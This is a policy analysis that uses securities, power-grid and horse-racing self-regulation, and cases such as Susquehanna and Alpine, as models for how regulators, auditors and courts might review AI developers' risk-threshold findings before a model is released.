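Securities traders in New York agreed on a set of rules in 1791, and their stock exchange later expelled members who broke its rules. After the crash of 1929, Congress created the SEC to supervise the exchanges. In 1938 it provided for similar private bodies to police dealers who traded outside the exchanges. Congress preferred this to expanding the SEC, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024). Congress later tightened the SEC's control over these bodies, and in 1983 it made membership compulsory for nearly all securities traders.

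The SRO for brokers and dealers is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit corporation that lives on its members' fees and fines. Stock exchanges are SROs too, and so are clearing houses, which complete trades after buyers and sellers have agreed on them. Section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act, the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, sets out how the SEC supervises them:

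1. An SRO that wants a new rule files it with the SEC, along with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The SEC publishes the proposal and takes comments.
2. The SEC must approve the rule if it finds the rule consistent with the Act, and must disapprove it otherwise. It has 45 days to decide or to open a longer proceeding, and can extend this to 90. A longer proceeding must end within 240 days of publication.
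3. The SRO enforces its rules against its members. When it punishes one, it must notify the SEC, and the member can ask the SEC to review the punishment.
4. A member that loses at the SEC can go to a federal appeals court, as can opponents of a rule that the SEC has approved.

The SRO's reasoning gets a different kind of test at each stage.

| Stage | Who tests the SRO's reasoning? | What is the test? |
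|---|---|---|
| New rule | The SEC, after public comment | The SEC must find for itself that the rule is consistent with the Act |
| Punishment of a member | The SEC | It reviews the record afresh and decides whether the member did what the SRO found and whether this broke the rules |
| Court review | A federal appeals court | It reviews the SEC's reasoning under the APA, and the SRO's only indirectly |

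Section 19 also requires an SRO to comply with its own rules, so the *Accardi* principle applies to these private bodies by statute. If an SRO breaks its rules, or fails to enforce them without a reasonable excuse, the SEC can censure it, limit its activities or revoke its registration.

Some changes, including new fees and new interpretations of existing rules, take effect as soon as the SRO files them. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend the change and examine it. A similar procedure would have been useful in February 2026, when OpenAI announced its interpretation of an ambiguous part of its framework in the same document that introduced GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI would have had to file the interpretation with a regulator, which could have suspended it while reviewing it.

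### The clearing house that wanted more capital

In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington considered how far the SEC could rely on an SRO's own analysis. The SRO was the Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), the only clearing house for options listed on US exchanges. Only five of the twelve exchanges that used OCC owned it. The firms that cleared trades through OCC, called clearing members, paid fees to cover its costs, and at the end of each year OCC refunded what it did not need.

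In 2014 OCC began to examine whether its $25 million reserve was large enough to cover its business, operational and pension risks. It decided it needed another $222 million immediately and a promise of $117 million more in an emergency. The five owners would supply the money and receive dividends in return. About half of the surplus fees would pay for those dividends, cutting clearing members' refunds roughly in half. The SEC approved the plan in 2016. Two exchanges that owned no OCC shares, a clearing member, and the trading firm Susquehanna challenged the approval.

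The main dispute was whether the dividends were a fair return or a windfall for the owners. The SEC had written that OCC's board, helped by independent outside experts, had determined that the dividends were reasonable. In *Susquehanna International Group, LLP v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Garland (2017) asked who the experts were, how the SEC knew they were independent, and how they had measured the owners' costs and risks. The SEC's order contained no answers to these questions. The agency did not appear to have identified the experts or seen their analysis, and the court concluded that it "took OCC's word for it".

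The SEC's lawyers replied that the agency could trust OCC's process. Directors who represented clearing members had negotiated with directors who represented the owners, and a large majority of the board had approved the plan. But the owners could veto some proposals, and only four of the nine clearing-member directors had voted for the plan. Exchanges that owned no shares had no part in the negotiations. In any case, Garland wrote, the SEC had to examine what the process had produced, because otherwise it would have to approve nearly anything OCC proposed.

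The SEC also argued that the plan's formula would keep the dividends reasonable. That would be true only if the formula was reasonable, and the SEC had never examined why the owners should get half of the surplus.

The court found the same lack of reasoning in four other parts of the SEC's order:

- **Amount of capital.** The SEC accepted OCC's target because OCC said it had used a "methodical and reasoned approach". An outside consultant had analyzed OCC's risks, but nothing indicated that the SEC knew who the consultant was or what the analysis involved.
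- **Cost to customers.** The SEC counted the plan's lower upfront fees but ignored the smaller refunds. It relied on a remark by OCC that "possibly a significant portion" of refunds never reached customers.
- **Unequal treatment.** If the owners had to supply emergency money and OCC did not repay it within two years, refunds would end permanently but dividends could resume. The SEC did not answer objections to this feature, and at one point described it wrongly.
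- **OCC's own bylaws.** OCC had promised to tell the other exchanges promptly about matters its chairman considered competitively significant. Critics said that it had kept the plan from them. The SEC noted only that OCC claimed to have followed its bylaws.

The court sent the case back to the SEC without deciding whether the plan was lawful. It left the plan in force, partly because the SEC might still be able to justify it and partly because OCC could undo it later if necessary.

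OCC then gave the SEC an expert report and confidential documents. It let its opponents see confidential material under a nondisclosure agreement, and they responded with their own expert. In February 2019, after the plan had been operating for about four years, the SEC (2019) rejected it because OCC had not shown that it met the Act's requirements. The agency still could not tell whether or how OCC's chairman had concluded that the plan lacked competitive significance. It also lacked the information to decide whether the dividends gave the owners an improper advantage.

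The SEC therefore reached the opposite result once it had to examine the evidence, although its membership had also changed since 2016. The exchange of confidential evidence is a useful precedent for AI. If a developer had to let an informed opponent read the confidential parts of its record under similar terms, someone besides the regulator could check for mistakes without the public learning how to make a weapon.

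### Accepting a developer's risk assessment

Suppose Congress allowed a developer to release a powerful model only after a federal regulator found that the model was below a risk threshold or had adequate safeguards. No US law requires this today. Under *Susquehanna*, the regulator could not approve the release merely because the developer had hired outside testers and its executives had studied their report. It would have to know who the testers were, what access they had, what they found, and why the developer thought these findings ruled out the danger.

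The regulator would not have to repeat every test. Garland said the SEC could either critically review OCC's analysis or perform its own. A small office with a few good biologists could critically review a developer's analysis even if it could not afford to perform its own.

In the OCC case, the capital target is the closest match to a developer's judgment about whether its model crosses a risk threshold, since OCC was estimating its own risks. A developer might also defend a finding much as the SEC defended OCC's plan, by pointing out that its safety committee had approved it. At OpenAI, the leadership appoints that committee's members and can decide without it, so the members are in a weaker position than OCC's clearing-member directors, who at least represented firms with a different financial interest. A developer might also argue that a model is safe because it scored below a cutoff.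 A regulator that never asked why the developer chose that cutoff would repeat the SEC's mistake about the dividend formula.

*Susquehanna* depends on a statute that requires the agency to make a finding. California's SB 53 does not require any official to find that a developer's risk assessment is sound, so a court would have no finding to review.

A legislature would also have to decide what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under Section 19, if the SEC misses its deadline, the proposed rule takes effect automatically, without any finding. An AI regulator with too few experts might miss many deadlines, and automatic approval would then put unexamined models on the market. With automatic refusal, a slow regulator could keep a useful product from the public indefinitely. Automatic refusal is easier to justify for downloadable models, because nobody can recall them after release.

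### Due weight on the power grid

Congress gave a private body's expertise a more formal role in regulating the electric grid. In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section, a private organization writes mandatory reliability standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) for this role in 2006.

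When NERC proposes a standard, FERC must decide whether it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory, and in the public interest. FERC must by statute give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise on the content of the standard, but it may not defer to NERC on the standard's effect on competition. NERC's engineers may know better than FERC how to keep a transmission line from failing, but power companies that help write a standard could use it to burden their rivals.

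Congress could divide questions about AI similarly. A regulator might give weight to a technical body's advice on how to test a model on virology, but not to its view that a competitor's release justifies weaker safeguards.

FERC cannot write a reliability standard itself, but it can send one back to NERC or order NERC to propose one on a particular subject. In March 2014, less than a year after gunmen shot out transformers at a substation near San Jose, it gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for physical security. NERC's proposal covered sites whose loss could cause "widespread instability". FERC approved the standard that November. Although FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, it told NERC to remove the word "widespread", because NERC had not defined it and grid operators might leave out critical sites.

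The grid model has a weakness that would be worse for AI. Courts defer to FERC on technical questions, and FERC gives weight to NERC. If NERC relied on a power company's own study, it is possible that no one outside the company examined the study closely. *Susquehanna* reduces this risk in securities regulation by requiring the SEC to do some of the analysis. If a statute directs an AI regulator to give due weight to an industry body, it should also require one of them to examine the developer's evidence directly.

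### Why the government must stay in control

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give a private body independent power to regulate other people. The body may only assist a government agency, which must be able to approve, reject or change what the body does. The doctrine protects firms and individuals from being governed by private parties that don't answer to the public.

The D.C. Circuit applied it to FINRA in November 2024. Alpine Securities, a broker, had replaced a $100 annual account fee with one of $5,000 a month. A FINRA panel found that Alpine had charged unreasonable fees and misappropriated customers' property. The panel ordered Alpine to stop charging the fees and expelled it from FINRA. The expulsion did not take effect while Alpine appealed within FINRA. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA had more power than the Constitution allows a private body. While the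 suit was pending, FINRA accused Alpine of violating the order more than 35,000 times and began a faster proceeding to expel it immediately. Alpine asked the court to halt that proceeding.

A majority of the court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision fully. Expulsion would have forced Alpine to stop trading, because federal law requires brokers to belong to a registered association and FINRA is the only one. Alpine could have asked the SEC to suspend the expulsion, but the agency could take weeks or months to answer, and its answer would not settle whether FINRA was right. Alpine might have gone out of business before the SEC completed a full review.

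The court decided only that Alpine would probably succeed, and it let FINRA continue with the proceeding. It did not block FINRA's other penalties, since FINRA can return a fine or withdraw a censure if the SEC disagrees. One judge would have stopped FINRA's enforcement against Alpine altogether. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, according to its docket for *No. 24-904* (2025).

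The court in *Alpine* was protecting a firm from FINRA, a private regulator, rather than protecting the public, but the distinction between reversible and irreversible penalties would also be useful for AI releases. A regulator could review a limited release after it began, if the developer could withdraw the model, but require review before any release of downloadable copies.

### The fight over horse racing

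Courts disagree about how much control an agency needs over a self-regulatory organization. In 2020 Congress empowered a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Horse owners' groups and several states challenged the arrangement. The Fifth Circuit's *HISA Petition Appendix* (2024) recounts that this federal appeals court struck the law down in 2022 because the Authority's rulemaking was not subordinate to the FTC. Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, add to or change the Authority's rules.

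That change satisfied the court about rulemaking but not about enforcement. In 2024 it objected that the Authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches and impose fines "all without" the FTC's "say-so", as quoted in the American Farriers Journal's *Fifth Circuit Court Again Rules HISA Unconstitutional*. Other appeals courts were less concerned. The appeals court in St. Louis reasoned that the law was not invalid in every application, because the FTC had broad power to bring the Authority's enforcement under its control.

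In June 2025 the Supreme Court told three appeals courts to reconsider their rulings on the racing law in light of its new decision upholding a telephone subsidy program that a private company helped to run. According to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, the appeals court in Cincinnati upheld the law in December 2025, but the one in New Orleans ruled against its enforcement powers again in June 2026, and the one in St. Louis had not yet ruled. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reports that the New Orleans court found the law gave a private body executive power without adequate federal oversight.

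The courts disagree mainly about whether an agency's power to control a private enforcer is enough, or whether the agency must be involved before the enforcer acts. If the Fifth Circuit is right, Congress could not create an AI safety body with its own power to search a developer's offices unless government officials approved the searches. FINRA has a partial defense against this objection that a new AI body would lack. The majority in *Alpine* noted that private exchanges were already holding hearings and fining members before Congress regulated them, so many of FINRA's procedures did not come from the government.

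Government control can be detailed. For example, the FTC published the Authority's 2026 budget for comment and then approved it 2–0. Even with this supervision, not everyone in the industry is satisfied. In September 2026, the owner of the Kentucky Derby asked the FTC to review the Authority's governance, transparency and technology controls (Tupikova, 2026, *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*).

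Who controls the agency also matters. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against laws that protect the heads of independent agencies such as the FTC from dismissal (Somin 2026, *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*). A president can therefore more easily replace officials who supervise a private regulator too strictly or not strictly enough. This makes the agency more accountable to voters, as the private nondelegation doctrine requires, but it would give less protection against a president who wanted a favored developer's model approved.

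### Juries and delay

FINRA also faces a challenge over jury trials. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the SEC must give a jury trial to anyone it seeks to fine for securities fraud. Eric Smith, who controlled a brokerage but had never registered with FINRA, wanted the same right. FINRA had barred him from the industry and ordered him to repay $130,000 to four investors after his company sold bonds using false statements.

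The appeals court in Cincinnati ruled against him in 2026 because he had not raised the argument before the SEC. But the majority remarked that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). In October, a broker fined by FINRA asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house proceedings (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026). An AI body that only decided whether a model had crossed a threshold would probably be less vulnerable to such challenges than one that fined developers.

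Delay is a more practical problem. FINRA spent four years investigating and penalizing Frank Black and his North Carolina firm, and the SEC took another four to decide his appeal. Part of the case then went back to FINRA and returned to the SEC, which took two more years. This account comes from the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026). The group opposes FINRA's powers and chose an example that helps its argument, but the OCC case also took four years from first filing to final rejection. An AI regulator could not use this timetable for decisions about models that developers replace within months. It would need a quick first review before release, with slower appeals afterward.

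### Who would take the SRO's place?

FINRA decides whether other firms have broken its rules, while an AI developer decides whether its own model is dangerous. The developer's counterpart in the securities system is therefore a broker such as Alpine. Nobody would let Alpine judge whether its own fees were fair and limit the SEC to checking how well it had explained its decision.

OCC is a closer match, because it proposed a plan that would pay its own owners and the SEC had to judge OCC's reasons for it. A developer could file changes to its safety framework with a regulator, which would approve them only if it found them consistent with a statute. This part of the securities model would work reasonably well for the framework's general rules. It would also close the gap in SB 53 that lets a company publish a relaxed threshold after releasing a model.

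Individual threshold calls fit less well because the main danger is leniency, and lenient calls are unlikely to be appealed. Section 19 lets people ask the SEC to review an SRO's decision to punish them, refuse them membership or limit their access to its services, but it does not give a customer the right to appeal when FINRA clears a broker. The SEC can act against an SRO that fails to enforce its rules, but it is more likely to notice a pattern of leniency than one bad decision. Similarly, a developer that found its own model safe would not appeal, and the people at risk might never learn that there was anything to appeal.

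An industry body would be a closer match for FINRA. Congress could require the largest developers to join an organization that set common thresholds and judged each member's models. The Frontier Model Forum already brings many of these companies together, but it has no legal power over them. Such a body could hire specialists whom a government office might struggle to recruit, and it would be judging models it had not built.

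However, the industry is small and its members compete fiercely. Executives from one company might be lenient toward another's model because their own was next in line for review, or strict because they wanted to delay a rival. Letting companies hold back their rivals also raises a constitutional concern. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. The Court objected especially to giving such power to private parties whose interests might conflict with their competitors'. An AI body would therefore need many directors from outside the industry, and oversight by a government agency that could overrule it and did not defer to it on competition.

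A licensed verifier, an independent company that a regulator authorizes to assess models, would have no product of its own to protect and could leave rule-writing to the regulator. But if developers chose and paid their verifiers, a strict verifier might lose business to a lenient one. FINRA limits such shopping around because brokers have no other association to join. A regulator could also limit it by assigning verifiers to developers.

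Under either arrangement, neither the developer nor the body that had just approved its model would want to reopen a finding that the model was below a threshold. The SEC can review an SRO's punishments on its own initiative. An AI regulator would need the same power over approvals, and enough staff to use it before the model was released.

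## Who could review a developer, and what could the reviewer order?

A regulator, a court, an accredited auditor, an evaluator working inside the company, or a committee of the company's board could review a developer's decision about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. The reviewer might ask whether the developer followed its own framework, whether it reasoned well from the evidence, or whether it was right about the model. Hard-look review is mainly about reasoning, but most existing and planned arrangements in the United States check compliance.

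### Five possible reviewers

The table is a rough comparison, since much would depend on the law that gave each reviewer its role.

| Reviewer | Access | Technical skill | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | What the parties file or a judge orders them to produce | Low | High | High, if somebody has the right to sue |
| Regulator | Whatever its statute allows | Depends on whether it can pay specialists | Fairly high, but open to political pressure and capture by industry | High, within its statute |
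| Accredited auditor | Broad, but only during the audit | Can be high | Weaker if the developer chooses and pays it | None |
| Embedded evaluator | Continuous, on terms the developer accepts | Can be high | Weaker if it needs the developer's goodwill to stay | None, unless it works for the government |
| Board committee | Potentially everything | Varies | Low, because it belongs to the company | High |

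Of the five possible reviewers, only the board committee can already examine a developer's internal information and stop a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that authority, but its members serve the organization whose decision they would be reviewing. A court is independent but has little technical skill.

How much skill a reviewer needs depends on the question. A judge can notice that a developer never answered a tester's objection, but finding out whether the objection was correct takes specialists with access to the model. A legislature could therefore have evaluators gather the facts, a regulator judge the developer's reasons, and a court check that the regulator had actually examined those reasons, as the court in *Susquehanna* required the SEC to do.

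### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone furthest toward requiring outside review. In July 2026 it became the third state, after California and New York, to regulate large AI developers. Its law requires annual independent audits starting in January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

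The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a copy with appropriate redactions.

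The audit is mainly a compliance check. The auditor does not have to decide whether the developer's thresholds are sensible or whether a model is dangerous. But the law, much like California's SB 53, bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor might have to examine the developer's grounds for a published finding. That would be close to reviewing the developer's reasoning, though auditors may interpret their task more narrowly.

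The auditor cannot order anything. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An annual audit could also come many months after a release.

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. The text on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". These organizations must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI models, so a developer could ask one to check its conclusion about a model as well as its compliance. If someone sues over harm from the model, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

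The other law regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires a public registry by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors, and the state can remove them from the registry. This may make audits more trustworthy, but the law does not provide for review of a threshold call.

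### Voluntary review

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls would mostly check whether a company has a sound process and follows it, not whether a particular finding was right.

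Embedded evaluators could look more closely at the reasoning, because they can ask employees why they trusted one test over another. In September Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. The Apollo Research team that OpenAI admitted in November is an early example, though it can publish findings only within the terms it negotiated.

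METR's assessment of part of Anthropic's first Risk Report came closer to a review of reasoning, because METR tested the company's written argument. Readers of such a review can compare the developer's argument with an informed critic's. But METR could only publish its opinion, and Anthropic was free to disagree and proceed.

The federal government has also examined models before release. In June 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before launch. This kind of review addresses the developer's conclusion about risk, since officials test the model themselves. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House said it would keep the framework secret, so a developer might not know which capabilities concern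 the government or what evidence would satisfy it.

### Federal examiners inside the company

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a more formal system in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and examine every developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

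ARI distinguishes "compliance assurance", which is a check on whether a developer follows its framework, from "adequacy assurance", which is a check on whether the framework itself meets the federal standards. The government could eventually share compliance work with accredited private verifiers, but it would never delegate adequacy work. ARI separates the two because compliance is a technical comparison with a published rule, while adequacy involves a choice about public policy.

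The split works well for a rule such as "run this test before release", but less well for one that calls for a "holistic judgment", because a verifier cannot tell whether the developer complied without deciding how good the judgment was. ARI partly avoids this problem by requiring developers to state their thresholds in terms of model behavior or test results, and to explain why their testing methods are sufficient.

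In ARI's fictional account of how the system might work, a developer called Unicorn AI hosts a standing team of 10 to 12 federal examiners, much as the largest banks host Federal Reserve supervisors. The examiners can read test results, threshold assessments and records of who raised which concerns. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before it starts using a new model internally, and a separate federal team gets 30 days to test a version of the model without safeguards.

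Unicorn's own tests had put the model just below its cybersecurity threshold. The federal team has better tools, gets further on hacking tasks and finds that the model is above the threshold. The lead examiner sends Unicorn a letter giving it seven days to respond. Unicorn agrees to repeat its tests with better methods and add safeguards, and its own framework requires it to halt internal use in the meantime.

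The federal team in this story reviews Unicorn's conclusion, so it can show that the answer was wrong without finding a gap in the explanation. Hard-look review could have missed the error if Unicorn had honestly explained a weak test. But Unicorn concedes quickly, so the story doesn't show what would happen if it had a good argument that the federal tests were unrealistic. The whole dispute also stays secret, so outside scientists can't judge who was right.

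ARI gives courts a prominent role only in emergencies. Senior officials could order a developer to stop training or using a model, add safeguards, or recall a model from service. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force during the court's expedited review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm".

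The court would be reviewing the government's order, not the developer's original decision. The regulator's ordinary findings would probably face APA review too, since the regulator would be a federal agency. But a developer could have trouble getting a court to hear its case. ARI proposes that when the developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should halt until they resolve the dispute. Courts mostly review final decisions, so an official who kept the dispute open could stop a release without giving a judge much to review. A deadline for a final written finding would prevent this by giving the developer a decision to challenge.

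### Deference to audit

A different proposal, in Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), would let courts rely on auditors for the technical questions. It covers federal agencies that use AI in their own decisions, such as whether to grant disability benefits, and applies to developers only by analogy.

Caputo argues that asking an agency to explain an AI system's output invites post hoc rationalization, because the explanation may have little to do with what produced the output. He would have courts ask instead whether the agency tested the system properly. The agency would have to document the system's purpose, performance and changes, try to make it fail, monitor it in use, and get independent confirmation that it met the audit standards. A court would then presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a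 specific flaw, such as bias that the agency's tests had missed. An agency that skipped the audit would face a more skeptical court.

If a legislature adapted this for threshold decisions, a developer could earn deference by submitting its tests to a qualified auditor. That would be a better basis for deference than the developer's claim to know its own model. It would also give audits more weight than California lawmakers have given them, and more than ARI would, since ARI rejects any presumption that a developer who passes an examination is free of liability.

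The analogy has two weaknesses. First, Caputo would replace explanations with audits mainly because nobody can yet reliably read an AI system's reasons, but people decide whether a threshold has been crossed, and they can say why they trusted a test or dismissed a warning. Second, an audit of the tests would not show whether executives had ignored the results because a rival was about to launch. The argument for audits would be stronger if developers handed much of their safety testing to AI systems, as Unicorn does later in ARI's story.

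The other weakness is the auditors' independence. Caputo would combine an agency's internal auditors with outside government bodies, such as the Government Accountability Office, and with central review of the most important systems. A court would have much less reason to defer to an auditor that the developer chose and paid. ARI's safeguards would help. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and in the final phase the government would assign a second verifier to each area of risk. A marked disagreement between the two verifiers would trigger further scrutiny.

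### Sending a decision back or withdrawing the model

When a court finds an agency's reasoning inadequate, it can remand the decision (send it back for better reasons) and can also vacate it (cancel it). When deciding whether to vacate as well, courts generally consider how serious the error is and how much disruption cancellation would cause. In *Susquehanna*, the court remanded without vacating.

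If a reviewer remanded a developer's finding about whether a model crosses a threshold, the developer would have to address the evidence it had ignored and decide again, though it might reach the same result. Vacating a finding that a model is below a threshold would not establish that the model is above it, so a statute would have to specify the consequences. If the statute allowed a release only with a valid finding, vacatur would require the developer to withdraw the model.

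A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but doing so can disrupt the work of people who rely on it. In summer 2026 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's most advanced models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it shut the models down for everyone. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days and notes that universities, hospitals and banks now depend on services that can disappear in this way. Caputo similarly argues that cancelling every government benefits decision made with a flawed AI system could harm millions of people whom the flaw never affected, so he often prefers a remand that leaves the decisions in place.

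Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numerical values that determine how it works), no order can withdraw the model, including a recall under ARI's plan. A court could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

Between a bare remand and a full withdrawal, a reviewer could order a developer to:

- limit a hosted model to customers it has vetted;
- turn off a risky feature, such as the ability to run code;
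- apply the safeguards for the higher threshold until it has decided again; or
- keep the weights private while it completes a missing test.

The third order would often best suit a poorly explained finding that a model is below a threshold. It protects the public in case the finding is wrong and gives the developer a reason to answer quickly. It would be excessive if the flaw were minor and the other evidence strongly supported the finding.

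### Can review keep up with releases?

Ordinary court review is too slow to control most releases. The table compares how long some of the legal disputes already described lasted with the time between new models.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the Defense Secretary's formal designation of Anthropic to the first court's final ruling on it | 177 days |
| From OCC's first filing of its capital plan to the SEC's final rejection | About 4 years |
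| From a remand to the FCC's response, by one litigator's estimate | 3 to 5 years |
| From OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol | About 5 months |
| From Google's updated Deep Think to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 week |

Even the fastest of these cases took longer than OpenAI took to move from one of these models to the other, and the parties could still appeal. The developer's rules may also change during a lawsuit.

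A late ruling can still be useful, because customers may go on using an older model for years, and a developer that reuses its reasoning for the next model would know that a court had rejected it. But a ruling cannot undo the release if it comes after a catastrophe or after the weights are public.

Review before release could be much quicker. In ARI's story, federal evaluators get 30 days to test the model before the company uses it internally, and they test it again before public release. If the second test also took 30 days, testing would take 60 days in total, about two-fifths of the five months between the OpenAI models in the table. The delay would be shorter if the company did other work during the tests. Examiners who already worked inside the company could also read its reasons as staff wrote them.

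A regulator could not repeat this for a model that changes every week, so it would need a rule about which updates require it. It could adapt the rule Caputo suggests for agencies, under which an update would presumptively need a new explanation if it moved a measured outcome by more than a preset amount. Google could not then have decided afterward whether Deep Think's jump of more than 50 points was "material".

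### The objection that this is licensing

If a developer may not release a model until an official accepts its reasons, the official is issuing a license, even if the law calls it something else. Trump's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". ARI stresses that its system would not license training runs, and that a developer could proceed after 30 days if the evaluators found nothing. But in ARI's scenario, a finished model cannot be used without going through the government's tests, and critics of licensing object to that requirement most.

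The Cato Institute warns that an agency with this power could favor established companies or punish ones that the president dislikes. It thinks the danger is especially great for AI because people use AI to express themselves. A judge found the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic to be retaliation under one of the two laws involved, so the danger is more than theoretical. Hard-look review would not remove it, because a hostile official can nearly always find another unanswered question in a long technical document.

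However, Cato calls the present informal process "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than a formal one. It reports that the government justified the export controls on Anthropic with verbal evidence and lifted them after private talks. Under a vetting system created by Congress, officials would at least have to publish reasons, and the company could appeal. De Mooy would require every review to end in one of a few defined outcomes, with a written rationale, and would let the developer release the model if the government missed its deadline.

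Those rules would apply the contemporaneous-reasons rule to the regulator as well as the developer. They would also make it harder for the regulator to block a release with one objection after another, particularly if it had to state them all in its first response. Automatic release after the deadline is a reasonable protection against delay for a hosted model, but not for downloadable weights. A legislature that wanted any effective review of weight releases would have to accept something close to a licensing requirement.
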